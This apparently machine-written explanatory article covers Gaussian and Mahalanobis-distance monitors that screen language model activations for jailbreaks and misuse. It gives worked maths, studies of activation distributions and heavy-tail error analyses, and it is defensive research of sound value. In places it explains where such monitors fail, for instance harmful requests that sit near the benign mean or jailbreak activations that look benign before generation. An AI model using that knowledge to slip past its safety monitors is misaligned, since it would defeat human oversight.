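# How reliable are Gaussian density assumptions when monitoring language model activations for misuse?

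## What does a Gaussian monitor compute, and what does it assume?

A Gaussian monitor screens a language model's inputs for misuse using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Its builders collect examples of harmless use, record the activations for each one, and fit a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions) to them. The monitor flags a new input if its activations lie far from that distribution, or nearer to a second Gaussian fitted to harmful examples. The targeted misuse includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse) and requests for dangerous instructions.

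The method takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations, and its simplest version needs no harmful examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that this is useful because new attacks and categories of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on known harmful examples can miss them. However, the builder has to make an assumption about how harmless data is distributed in a space with thousands of dimensions, and can't check that assumption by plotting the data.

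### Activations, and where monitors read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one token position, and d is the number of coordinates in that vector. Models with seven or eight billion parameters commonly have d = 4096.

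A prompt of three hundred tokens produces three hundred activations at every layer, so the monitor's builder has to choose which to use. Chen and colleagues take one vector per exchange, from the residual stream at the last token of the model's response. They use a mid-to-late layer (layer 25 in LLaMA3-8B), where they expect that safety-relevant features have formed but the representation has not yet narrowed towards choosing the next word. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the final hidden layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt at every layer, so that its filter can act before the model writes anything.

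What a monitor can detect depends on which token positions it reads. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that the activations for jailbreak prompts often lie among those for benign prompts when the model has just finished reading the prompt, and move towards the harmful region only as the model writes its answer. Their monitor therefore reads every generated token, in eight layers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, within a single layer, the direction that separates harmful from benign prompts at the last token is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates them after pooling over all tokens. There is therefore little reason to expect a mean and covariance fitted to one layer, read in one way, to carry over to another layer or another way of reading it.

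### Mean, covariance and squared distance

Suppose the builder has n harmless examples, the benign reference set. The mean μ is the average of their activations, coordinate by coordinate. The covariance Σ is a d-by-d matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of two deviations, that of coordinate i from its mean and that of coordinate j from its mean, so the diagonal holds the variances. The monitor's score for a new activation x is the squared Mahalanobis distance, after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who introduced the measure in 1936:

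D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

D² can also be computed using the principal components of the covariance, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. For each of the d components, we square the distance between x and the mean in that direction and divide by the variance in that direction. D² is the sum of these d values.

In a two-coordinate example small enough to work by hand, the four benign activations are (12, 5), (8, 3), (11, 6) and (9, 2). Their mean is (10, 4). Each coordinate has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 2, so when one coordinate is high the other tends to be high too. The principal directions are the two diagonals. The variance is 4.5 along the rising diagonal, where both coordinates go up together, and 0.5 along the falling diagonal, where one goes up as the other goes down.

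Two new points, P = (13, 7) and Q = (13, 1), are both 4.24 units from the mean in ordinary distance, which is 18 when squared. P lies along the rising diagonal, so the monitor gives it a squared distance of 18 / 4.5 = 4. Q lies along the falling diagonal, where benign examples vary less, so it gets 18 / 0.5 = 36. Each of Q's coordinates is only about 1.9 standard deviations from its mean, so a monitor that checked coordinates one at a time would miss Q, even though no benign example has a similar combination.

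### The forms in use

The simplest version, the one-class monitor, fits a single Gaussian to benign activations and flags any input whose squared Mahalanobis distance, D², exceeds a threshold. The logarithm of a Gaussian density equals a constant minus half of D², so flagging a large distance is the same as flagging a low density. Feng and colleagues build this kind of detector from safe conversations, and Chen and colleagues use one as a baseline, with a pool of about 206,000 safe examples per model.

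A builder who also has harmful examples can fit one Gaussian to each class and ask which is the better fit. Write μ₀ for the benign mean and μ₁ for the harmful mean, and assume that both classes have the same covariance Σ. Multiplying out the two squared distances gives

D₀²(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀

D₁²(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, the only one that is quadratic in x, appears in both lines. Subtracting removes it:

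D₀²(x) − D₁²(x) = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + a constant

The remaining expression is a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which the monitor compares with a threshold. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). In the toy example, suppose the harmful mean is (13, 5), which is 3 above the benign mean on the first coordinate and 1 above it on the second. The LDA weights are then about 2.44 and −1.56. The second weight is negative even though harmful inputs are higher on that coordinate on average, because the two coordinates ordinarily rise together in benign inputs and LDA discounts that shared variation.

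Mohammad and Bayazıt compute such a direction at every layer, project the prompt's activation onto each, and feed a summary of the projections across layers to a small neural network. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, apply the same formula to residual-stream activations to detect wrong answers. They also run a logistic probe, a linear classifier trained to separate the labelled activations without modelling their density.

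If the two covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. They leave a term in xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x, which makes the boundary between the classes curve. *WAQS* (2026), a paper on probing and steering language models, proves that Gaussian classes need a quadratic rule when their covariances differ but only a linear one when they are equal. It also proves that if the shared covariance is the identity matrix, the difference of means gives the right direction. Builders often have to use one covariance for both classes because harmful examples are usually scarce. The statistics paper *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* (2026) explains that estimating a separate matrix for each class is infeasible when some classes have too few cases.

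Liu and colleagues fit separate covariances to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, and score each generated token by D₀² − D₁². A full comparison of the two densities would add a term for the overall size of each covariance. That term is the same for every input, so leaving it out only moves the threshold.

These forms treat a novel input differently. A one-class monitor flags it because it is far from the data the monitor was fitted to. LDA scores it along a single direction and ignores anything unusual in the other 4095 directions. With separate covariances, the result depends on which class is more spread out in the direction of the novelty. If the harmful class is, the input is classified as harmful even if it is unlike the harmful examples.

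### Measuring a monitor's errors

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs a monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a tolerable false-positive rate, because AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag a third or a half of benign traffic. Chen and colleagues' one-class Gaussian baseline had similar AUROCs on LLaMA3-8B (0.913) and Gemma 4 26B (0.901), but at a 5% false-positive rate it caught 41% of harmful inputs on LLaMA3 and 64% on Gemma. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports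 a starker case, in which a deployed nine-billion-parameter classifier (not a Gaussian monitor) had an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.30 at a 1% false-positive rate.

### From image classifiers to chat assistants

The method came to neural networks through image recognition. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. It gave each image class its own mean and all classes the same covariance, then scored a new image by its distance to the closest class. In one test on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method rejected 90.9% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

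Müller and Hein (2025) state in *Mahalanobis++* that this version assumes the features of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues had defended this assumption by appealing to softmax, the step that turns a classifier's scores into class probabilities. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce probabilities of exactly the softmax form, by the same cancellation that yields LDA, so they reasoned that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" a Gaussian. But other distributions lead to the same form, so a softmax layer is weak evidence that its input features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues' detection results are stronger evidence, but they support the usefulness of the distance as a score rather than the claim that the features are Gaussian.

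In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the distance to text, using it to detect requests that a dialogue system does not support. On a dataset with 150 supported kinds of request, the distance computed on the transformer RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the supported requests, which packed each kind into a tight cluster. Without that step, they could not see a clear difference between supported and unsupported requests in the components of the distance. A general-purpose chat model has not been trained this way on the monitor's benign classes, so the result may not transfer. A single mean for all supported requests did about as well as 150 means and was more robust when training data were scarce. One-class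 misuse monitors now use a single mean.

Anthropic researchers applied this approach to harmful requests in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They fitted a mean and covariance to activations from a dataset of requests for help, then tested whether prompts from a second dataset, collected for harmlessness training, scored as more distant. The score was a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a second, cruder distance from D². The middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model did best, with an AUROC of about 0.85. Adding ten labelled harmful prompts raised that to 0.94. With the same ten prompts, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, roughly matching what the model 4,000 times its size achieved without them.

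### What squared distance should look like if the model is right

Suppose benign activations follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Whitening subtracts the mean from an activation, rotates the result onto the principal directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This gives d independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d.

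With two coordinates, 1% of benign inputs should exceed a squared distance of 9.21. A threshold there passes P, at 4, and flags Q, at 36. It is also more than four times the mean of 2, which leaves a wide margin. High dimension removes the margin:

| Coordinates (d) | Mean of D² | Standard deviation | 1% threshold | Threshold above mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9.21 | 360% |
| 4096 | 4096 | about 90 | about 4310 | 5% |

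With 4096 independent contributions, high and low ones average out, so the Gaussian model predicts that practically every benign activation lies at nearly the same distance from the mean, with almost none close to it.

The predicted mean does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. It follows from the definition of covariance that the average of D² equals d for any distribution with covariance Σ. (The four toy points each have a squared distance of exactly 2.) The standard deviation of 90 does depend on the Gaussian shape, and the threshold of 4310 is set using that standard deviation. Checking that benign distances average about 4096 on the examples used to estimate the covariance therefore does not test whether the threshold is right.

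### Three uses of the Gaussian model

Monitor builders use the Gaussian to set the threshold by formula, to rank inputs from ordinary to suspicious, and to justify estimating only a mean and a covariance. The Gaussian can fail at one of these and still work for another.

The Gaussian assumption is most fragile when it is used to set the threshold by formula. If all squared distances, for benign and harmful inputs alike, are 5% larger in use than the chi-square calculation predicts, the benign average rises to about 4300, and about 46% of benign inputs exceed the threshold of 4310 instead of the expected 1%. AUROC doesn't change, because multiplying every score by 1.05 preserves their order. The usual alternative is to set the threshold from observed scores. Feng and colleagues use the score that 1% of safe test conversations exceed, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution,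 only that future benign traffic resembles those conversations.

Ranking inputs by D² requires weaker assumptions than setting a threshold from the formula. If benign activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but their contours of equal density are still ellipsoids with the proportions of Σ and density still falls from the centre outwards, then a larger D² still means a less typical input, even though the formula's threshold is wrong. However, even a perfect Gaussian fit doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, because it describes only benign activations. Chen and colleagues note that whether their own detector can use the geometry of safe data to separate safe from unsafe inputs also depends on the unsafe distribution. For example, a harmful request that reads like an ordinary chemistry question may produce activations close to the benign mean, in which case no measure of distance from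 that mean will detect it.

A Gaussian is completely determined by its mean and covariance. At d = 4096, the builder has to estimate 4096 means and about 8.4 million distinct covariance entries. Other distributions have structure that these numbers omit. Suppose that on some coordinate, half of benign inputs cluster around −3 and half around +3, each cluster with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. An input at 0 is three standard deviations from the center of either cluster, but the monitor gives it a squared distance of zero, which marks it as the most typical input possible.

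How often a single mean fits real activations poorly in this way seems to vary by model. Chen and colleagues also tested a mixture of several Gaussians, which can fit separate clusters. Averaged over their five larger models, the mixture barely improved on one Gaussian, with an AUROC of 0.903 against 0.893. It did much better than one Gaussian on GPT-oss 20B, with 0.925 against 0.843, but worse on Gemma.

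A mean and a covariance can still be useful when activations are not Gaussian. Mohammad and Bayazıt define their LDA direction without assuming a density, as the direction that maximizes the distance between class means relative to the scatter within classes, and this gives the same weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The formula still needs a good estimate of Σ. A benign reference set of a few thousand examples is small for estimating 8.4 million entries, and errors in those entries distort the threshold and the ranking even when the activations are perfectly Gaussian.

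## Are transformer activations Gaussian?

Transformer activations are not Gaussian as whole vectors, although many of their one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian. If a vector is Gaussian, its projection onto any direction, including each coordinate axis, follows a bell curve, and its squared distance from the mean follows a chi-square distribution. Data can be close to Gaussian in every coordinate and almost every projection and still have squared distances that are far from chi-square. This matters more for a one-class monitor, which depends on all directions at once, than for LDA, which needs only one projection to be close to Gaussian.

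### Single coordinates

Much of the evidence for a Gaussian shape comes from work on making models run more efficiently. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, ran web text through Llama-3-8B and plotted the activations at three depths. A transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The vectors entering these blocks looked roughly Gaussian, while the intermediate vectors inside them looked Laplacian, with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, found that hidden states in Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers.

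Both groups judged the shape by eye, from histograms that pooled all the coordinates of a hidden state. Such a histogram can look Gaussian even when no single coordinate does. Suppose each coordinate takes two values, slightly above and slightly below its average, and the 4096 averages follow a bell curve. The pooled histogram is then a bell curve as well, but it shows how coordinates differ from one another, while a monitor's covariance describes how each coordinate varies from prompt to prompt. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues also plotted vectors that Llama had normalised (rescaled to a standard size for each token), whereas most monitors read the residual stream before that step.

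*RDQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the residual stream of LLaMA-3-8B. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a Gaussian. The paper reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed, but it lists six that passed, so its count is off by one. A failed test doesn't show how a layer differs from a Gaussian, but the paper also plots layer 23, where the values form two humps.

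### Projections onto one direction

A projection is a weighted sum of coordinates, v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions, as long as no small group of terms dominates the sum.

Kurtosis shows how strong this effect is. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so extreme values raise it sharply. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is whatever remains after subtracting that 3. A Laplacian has an excess kurtosis of 3, and a flat, uniform distribution has −1.2. If the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, the projection has excess kurtosis

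κ (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_d⁴)

With equal weights, the bracket is 1/d. A projection of 4096 Laplacian coordinates therefore has an excess kurtosis of 3/4096, or about 0.0007, and is indistinguishable from a Gaussian in practice.

This benefit does not extend to squared distance. The square of each coordinate has variance 2 + κ, so the sum has variance d(2 + κ). For the Laplacian coordinates, its standard deviation is about 143, compared with the 90 that the chi-square distribution predicts. Someone who examined only projections would conclude that the Gaussian model fits almost perfectly, even though the standard deviation of the squared distance is more than 50% larger than the model predicts.

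Real coordinates are correlated, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but random projections of real activations are still close to Gaussian. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) projected a million residual-stream activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base onto 32,768 random directions, and found excess kurtosis near zero in all three models.

*Expected Attention* makes practical use of near-Gaussian projections. The attention from one token to another depends on the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, which amounts to a projection of the query. Devoto and colleagues treat future queries as Gaussian and use their mean and covariance to predict how much attention each token will receive. They estimated the mean and covariance from the first 1,000 tokens of 5,000-token texts, and their predictions correlated strongly with the attention they then observed.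 This shows that the Gaussian model ranks tokens well, but the predicted amounts could still be wrong.

Activations are less Gaussian along interpretable directions than along random ones. Liu and Han also used independent component analysis (ICA), which whitens the data and then searches for the directions along which it is least Gaussian. Excess kurtosis was 298 along a direction that responds to the word "after", 33 along one that responds to scientific citations, and 31 along one that responds to the language of video gaming. Projections onto such a direction are small for most tokens and very large for a few. Directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into rarely active features, fell between the random directions and the ICA directions.

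A search for unusual directions will always find something slightly unusual, even in Gaussian data, so Liu and Han tested their components on newly written sentences. "The puppy ran after the ball" scored −22.7 on the "after" component, and replacing "after" with "through" changed the score to +1.5. The sign is arbitrary in ICA, so only the drop in magnitude matters. The result is strong evidence against a joint Gaussian, because all directions in a whitened Gaussian are alike and ICA would have nothing to find.

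A check on random directions is therefore a poor guide to how activations are distributed along the direction an LDA monitor will use. The builder picks that direction because it separates harmful from benign inputs, and it could behave like the "after" component, with small values on nearly all benign prompts and large values on a few.

### Normality tests on a detection task

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested activations for normality in a setting closer to monitoring. They ran factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets (4,135, 5,848 and 20,000 examples) through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the activation at the last token. They used the D'Agostino-Pearson test, which combines skewness (a measure of asymmetry, zero for a Gaussian) with kurtosis. The test rejected normality for both factual and hallucinated answers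 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with p-values below 0.0001. Absolute skewness was at most 0.55, and excess kurtosis ranged from −1.1 to +0.2.

The paper does not specify the projection behind these numbers. The most likely candidate is the direction from the factual mean to the hallucinated mean, since the test requires a single number per example and the surrounding analysis concerns that direction. It is not quite the LDA direction, which also accounts for the covariance.

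The p-values reflect sample size as well as the shape of the distribution, so rejection in nine out of nine conditions does not show that the departures from a Gaussian are large. In a sample of n values from a true Gaussian, skewness varies around zero with a standard error of about √(6/n), and excess kurtosis with one of about √(24/n). If each class in the largest dataset has 10,000 examples, these standard errors are 0.024 and 0.049, and a skewness of about 0.1 is enough on its own for a p-value of 0.0001. At that skewness, roughly 1.2% of values fall beyond the point where a Gaussian has 1%, a difference few builders would care about. At a skewness of 0.55, the share is about 2%, which doubles the error rate on that side.

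An excess kurtosis of −1.1 is close to that of a uniform distribution. Two equal Gaussian clusters with centres 3.4 standard deviations apart would also produce it. In either case the tails are lighter than a Gaussian's, so a threshold far out in the tail would flag fewer benign inputs than the formula predicts. Along this projection, Lee, Seo and Lim saw flat or two-humped distributions in some conditions and no sign of the very heavy tails found elsewhere with ICA.

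### The length of the vector

Averaging over coordinates can hide a departure from Gaussianity that matters a great deal to a one-class monitor. Suppose some prompts produce larger deviations from the mean than others in every coordinate at once. We can model this by multiplying each prompt's Gaussian vector by a factor specific to that prompt. All coordinates share the factor, so summing over them doesn't average it away.

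If the square of the factor has mean 1 and standard deviation c, every projection has an excess kurtosis of 3c², and the squared distance has a standard deviation of at least c times d. With c = 0.1, the excess kurtosis is 0.03, which is far too small to notice in a histogram. But at d = 4096, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 420, more than four times the 90 that chi-square predicts. Projections can therefore look Gaussian even when the chi-square distribution fits the squared distance badly.

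Liu and Han rescaled every activation to the same length before computing kurtosis, so their measurements can't settle how much lengths vary. They rescaled because a few tokens with very long vectors kept disrupting the ICA fit. With a million raw activations per layer, the fit met their strict convergence criterion in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and rescaling raised this to 8. Lengths evidently vary a lot between tokens in ordinary text. But a monitor's false-positive rate depends on how much they vary between prompts at one fixed position, which may be much less.

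### Massive activations

Some of the longest vectors are long because of a few very large coordinates. A coordinate is usually called a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open models from eight families on 5,000 texts totaling about 19.5 million tokens, and found massive activations in 20 of the models. In 22 of the 24, the model's largest activation occurred in the residual stream.

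The sizes differ enormously. These examples come from one representative layer of each model:

| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | about 7,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | about 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | about 180 |

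Within a family, bigger models usually have higher peaks, but family matters more than size. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size in the two pairs that Chen, Tian and colleagues compared.

Massive activations sit mainly at the first token of the text. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced their origin in Qwen3-4B. The first token's vector is ordinary in the early layers, until a single layer enlarges it several hundred times and the residual stream carries it forward. From there on, the vector keeps nearly the same length and direction whatever the input. This is surprising because Qwen3-4B has no fixed start token, so the first token is the first piece of the user's text.

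Chance in training determines which coordinates carry the massive activations. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the model Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between their three largest coordinates. Within a training run, these coordinates settled early, and they stayed the same across ten unrelated texts. A builder therefore can't reuse the coordinates from another model, but can find them with a few prompts.

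*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found smaller outliers in fixed coordinates at every token position, with the most extreme at the first token. It reported an average kurtosis of 1,657 for a standard model. This was computed across the coordinates of a single vector, whereas a monitor's Gaussian assumption concerns variation across inputs, so the high value doesn't show that the assumption is wrong. For example, a coordinate that stays within a few units of 500 for every prompt raises this kurtosis enormously, but its values may still follow a Gaussian centred on 500, and the monitor removes that offset when it subtracts the mean.

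Massive activations cause trouble when they occur for only some prompts. If a coordinate is close to zero for 999 prompts and 17,664 for one, its excess kurtosis across prompts is about 1,000. That one prompt also raises the coordinate's estimated standard deviation to more than 500, so the monitor can no longer detect ordinary changes of a few units in that coordinate.

Monitors that read the last token avoid the massive activations on the first token, but delimiters such as full stops and line breaks can have them too, and chat prompts commonly end with a special marker or a line break. The studies above mostly used ordinary text, so a builder has to check whether the closing marker has massive activations in each model.

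When a monitor averages activations over all tokens, an extreme value at the first token can make the average depend mostly on prompt length. Suppose the first token has the value 17,664 in one coordinate, the size found in Qwen3-8B, and the other tokens are close to zero there. The average in that coordinate is 177 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 18 for a prompt of 1,000, so an unusually short benign prompt will look anomalous. Excluding the first token from the average removes the problem.

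In some newer models, the choice of layer also makes a large difference. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, which alternate standard attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. They found that massive activations peak immediately before each standard-attention layer. In test models with 1.3 billion parameters and one standard-attention layer in every twelve, magnitudes between the peaks averaged 7% to 27% of the peak, depending on the design. With one in every three, they averaged 78% to 93%. Moving a monitor by one layer can therefore change the scale of its largest inputs several-fold.

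### Clusters

A distribution can also fail to be Gaussian by breaking up into groups. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 Gaussians to residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations for each fit. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, gives every component k its own mean μ_k and a simplified covariance:

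C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

Here W_k holds ten directions of variation specific to that component, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all components share.

Many components had a recognisable subject. One in Llama covers text about film genres, and another covers uses of the word "National". Gemma's activations tended to group by token and Llama's by topic, even with 32,000 components.

A mixture model with 32,000 components will divide up any cloud of points, even a perfectly Gaussian one, and the pieces will be meaningful if nearby points have related meanings. Finding meaningful components therefore doesn't show that the activations form thousands of separate clumps. In a sample of 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, which fits adjoining regions better than isolated clumps. A more direct test would be to fit both a single Gaussian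 and a mixture, then compare how probable each makes activations that neither was fitted to. Shafran and colleagues' main evaluations instead measure how well the components help people interpret and steer the model.

Even adjoining regions cause difficulty for a single Gaussian if their local covariances differ from the overall one. For a mixture with weights π_k and overall mean μ, the overall covariance is

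Σ = Σ_k π_k C_k + Σ_k π_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

where Σ_k means a sum over components. The first sum is the average variation within groups, and the second is the variation between them. Take a direction in which each group has variance 1 and the group means have variance 8. The overall variance is 9. A cooking question that sits three standard deviations from other cooking questions in that direction should contribute 9 to the squared distance. If cooking questions as a group are near the overall mean, it contributes only 1, because the single Gaussian treats the deviation as an ordinary difference between topics.

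Chen, Kur and colleagues used a mixture of Gaussians to account for groups of activations in safety data, but on average it barely improved on a single Gaussian. One possible reason is that when a monitor uses activations from the end of each exchange, the closing token is often the same every time. Groups based on token identity, which are prominent in Gemma, would then be missing from the benign reference set, leaving only those based on topic or style.

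### From general text to a monitor's inputs

The same consideration applies to most of the evidence above. Liu and Han, like Shafran and colleagues, sampled tokens from throughout a general text corpus. A monitor's reference set, by contrast, has one vector per prompt, either taken from a fixed token position or averaged across positions.

Averaging over tokens should reduce some of the most extreme departures from a Gaussian. If a direction has an excess kurtosis of 298 across tokens, and the tokens in a prompt were independent, the average over 300 tokens would have an excess kurtosis of about 1. This works for a direction that responds to a single word, but not for one that responds to the topic, because the topic shifts every token in the prompt the same way. Liu and Han found that components with heavier tails tended to need less context (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50), so averaging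 should help most where the tails are heaviest. Components that depend on a longer stretch of text become more common in deeper layers, but many single-word components remain there.

Lee, Seo and Lim studied the setting closest to misuse monitoring, with labelled classes and one activation per example, but their classes were factual and hallucinated answers. None of the studies in this section tested whether activations from benign and harmful prompts are normally distributed, or compared the squared distances of benign prompts with the chi-square prediction. Applying the hallucination results to misuse would be risky, because in a small pilot, Lee, Seo and Lim found that their detection direction did no better than chance when they moved from answers supplied to the model to answers it had written.

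A builder can make the missing measurement by computing squared distances for benign prompts left out of the fit and comparing the spread of those distances with the theoretical 90. A larger spread would show that the chi-square threshold is unsafe for that model, layer and position. It would not by itself show that the activations are non-Gaussian, because errors in the estimated covariance also distort the squared distances of new prompts.

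## How do heavy tails change a monitor's error rates?

Heavy tails make a one-class monitor flag too many benign inputs if its threshold is set by the Gaussian formula, and miss harmful ones if its threshold is set from observed scores. Both effects are largest when a prompt's scale varies in all coordinates at once.

### Why a Gaussian vector has nearly constant length

The squared length of a vector is the sum of its d squared coordinates. For a Gaussian with variance λᵢ along principal direction i, and a mean whose component in that direction is μᵢ, the squared length has

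mean = Σᵢ (λᵢ + μᵢ²)

variance = Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ)

With a mean of zero, every λᵢ equal to 1 and d = 4096, these formulas give the chi-square mean of 4096 and standard deviation of about 90 for the squared length. The length averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so 99% of vectors have lengths between 62 and 66. The raw length varies much more if one direction holds most of the variance. Whitening equalises the variances, so the length of a whitened Gaussian vector always has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

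Multiplying one of these vectors by 1.1 raises its squared distance by 21%, from 4096 to about 4956, an increase of more than nine standard deviations. The change can't be detected from any single coordinate, because a typical value of 1 becomes only 1.1. A monitor that adds up 4096 squares is extremely sensitive to overall scale, and that sensitivity is useful only if benign prompts all have the same scale.

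### A worked example

The multivariate t distribution is a convenient model of benign prompts whose scale varies. Draw a Gaussian vector z with mean zero and unit covariance, then multiply it by a random scale s that all its coordinates share:

x = s z, where s² = 28/W

Here W follows a chi-square distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. The average of 1/W is 1/28, so s² averages 1 and x also has unit covariance. Each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 6/(30 − 4), or about 0.23, which few people would notice in a histogram.

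The squared distance is D² = s²Q = 28Q/W, where Q is the squared length of z. Q stays within a few percent of 4096, so nearly all the variation in D² comes from W.

The Gaussian formula gives a threshold of about 4310 for flagging 1% of benign inputs. A benign input exceeds it when 28 × 4096/W > 4310, or W < 26.6. Because W follows a chi-square distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, the monitor actually flags about 36% of benign inputs. The rate is this high because the threshold is only 5% above the average squared distance, while s² has a standard deviation of 28%.

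To get back to 1%, the builder needs to set the threshold at the true 99th percentile. W falls below 14.95 in 1% of cases, which gives a threshold of 28 × 4096/14.95, or about 7670. Allowing for the small variation in Q raises it to about 7680.

Suppose harmful activations are benign ones moved by a fixed vector whose squared distance is 1000. This adds 1000 to D² on average, plus a cross term whose standard deviation is only about 63. The monitor then catches a harmful input only if the benign part of its squared distance exceeds 6680, which requires W < 17.2 and happens 3% of the time. If benign activations were Gaussian, harmful squared distances would average 5096 with a standard deviation of 110, and nearly all would exceed 4310.

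| | Gaussian | t, 30 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of benign D² | 90 | about 1140 |
| False-positive rate at 4310 | 1% | 36% |
| Threshold for a true 1% | 4310 | about 7680 |
| Recall at that threshold | nearly 100% | 3% |
| AUROC | nearly 1 | about 0.76 |

The choice of 30 degrees of freedom is arbitrary, but error rates are still high when the tails are much lighter. With 300 degrees of freedom, the excess kurtosis is 0.02. The formula's threshold then flags about 26% of benign inputs, and a corrected threshold catches only about 60% of harmful ones.

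Fitting the right distribution would not restore the lost recall, because the exact t density ranks inputs in the same order as D². Benign prompts vary so much in distance that a shift of 1000 is small by comparison.

A monitor that scores inputs along the direction of the shift, such as LDA or a logistic probe, would catch essentially all of the harmful inputs. These have moved by √1000, or about 32 standard deviations, along that direction, while 99% of benign inputs lie less than 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

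### Feature length in image classifiers

The best evidence that this happens in real networks comes from vision models. Müller and Hein studied why the Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar images well with some classifiers and badly with others. They tested 44 models trained on ImageNet, scoring each image by its distance to the nearest of 1,000 class means. The features came from the last layer before classification, whereas most misuse monitors read middle-layer activations.

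The image classifier SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but at a 5% false-positive rate it missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO test set. An older vision transformer (ViT) was less accurate on ImageNet, at 84.5%, but missed only 31.3% of the unfamiliar images.

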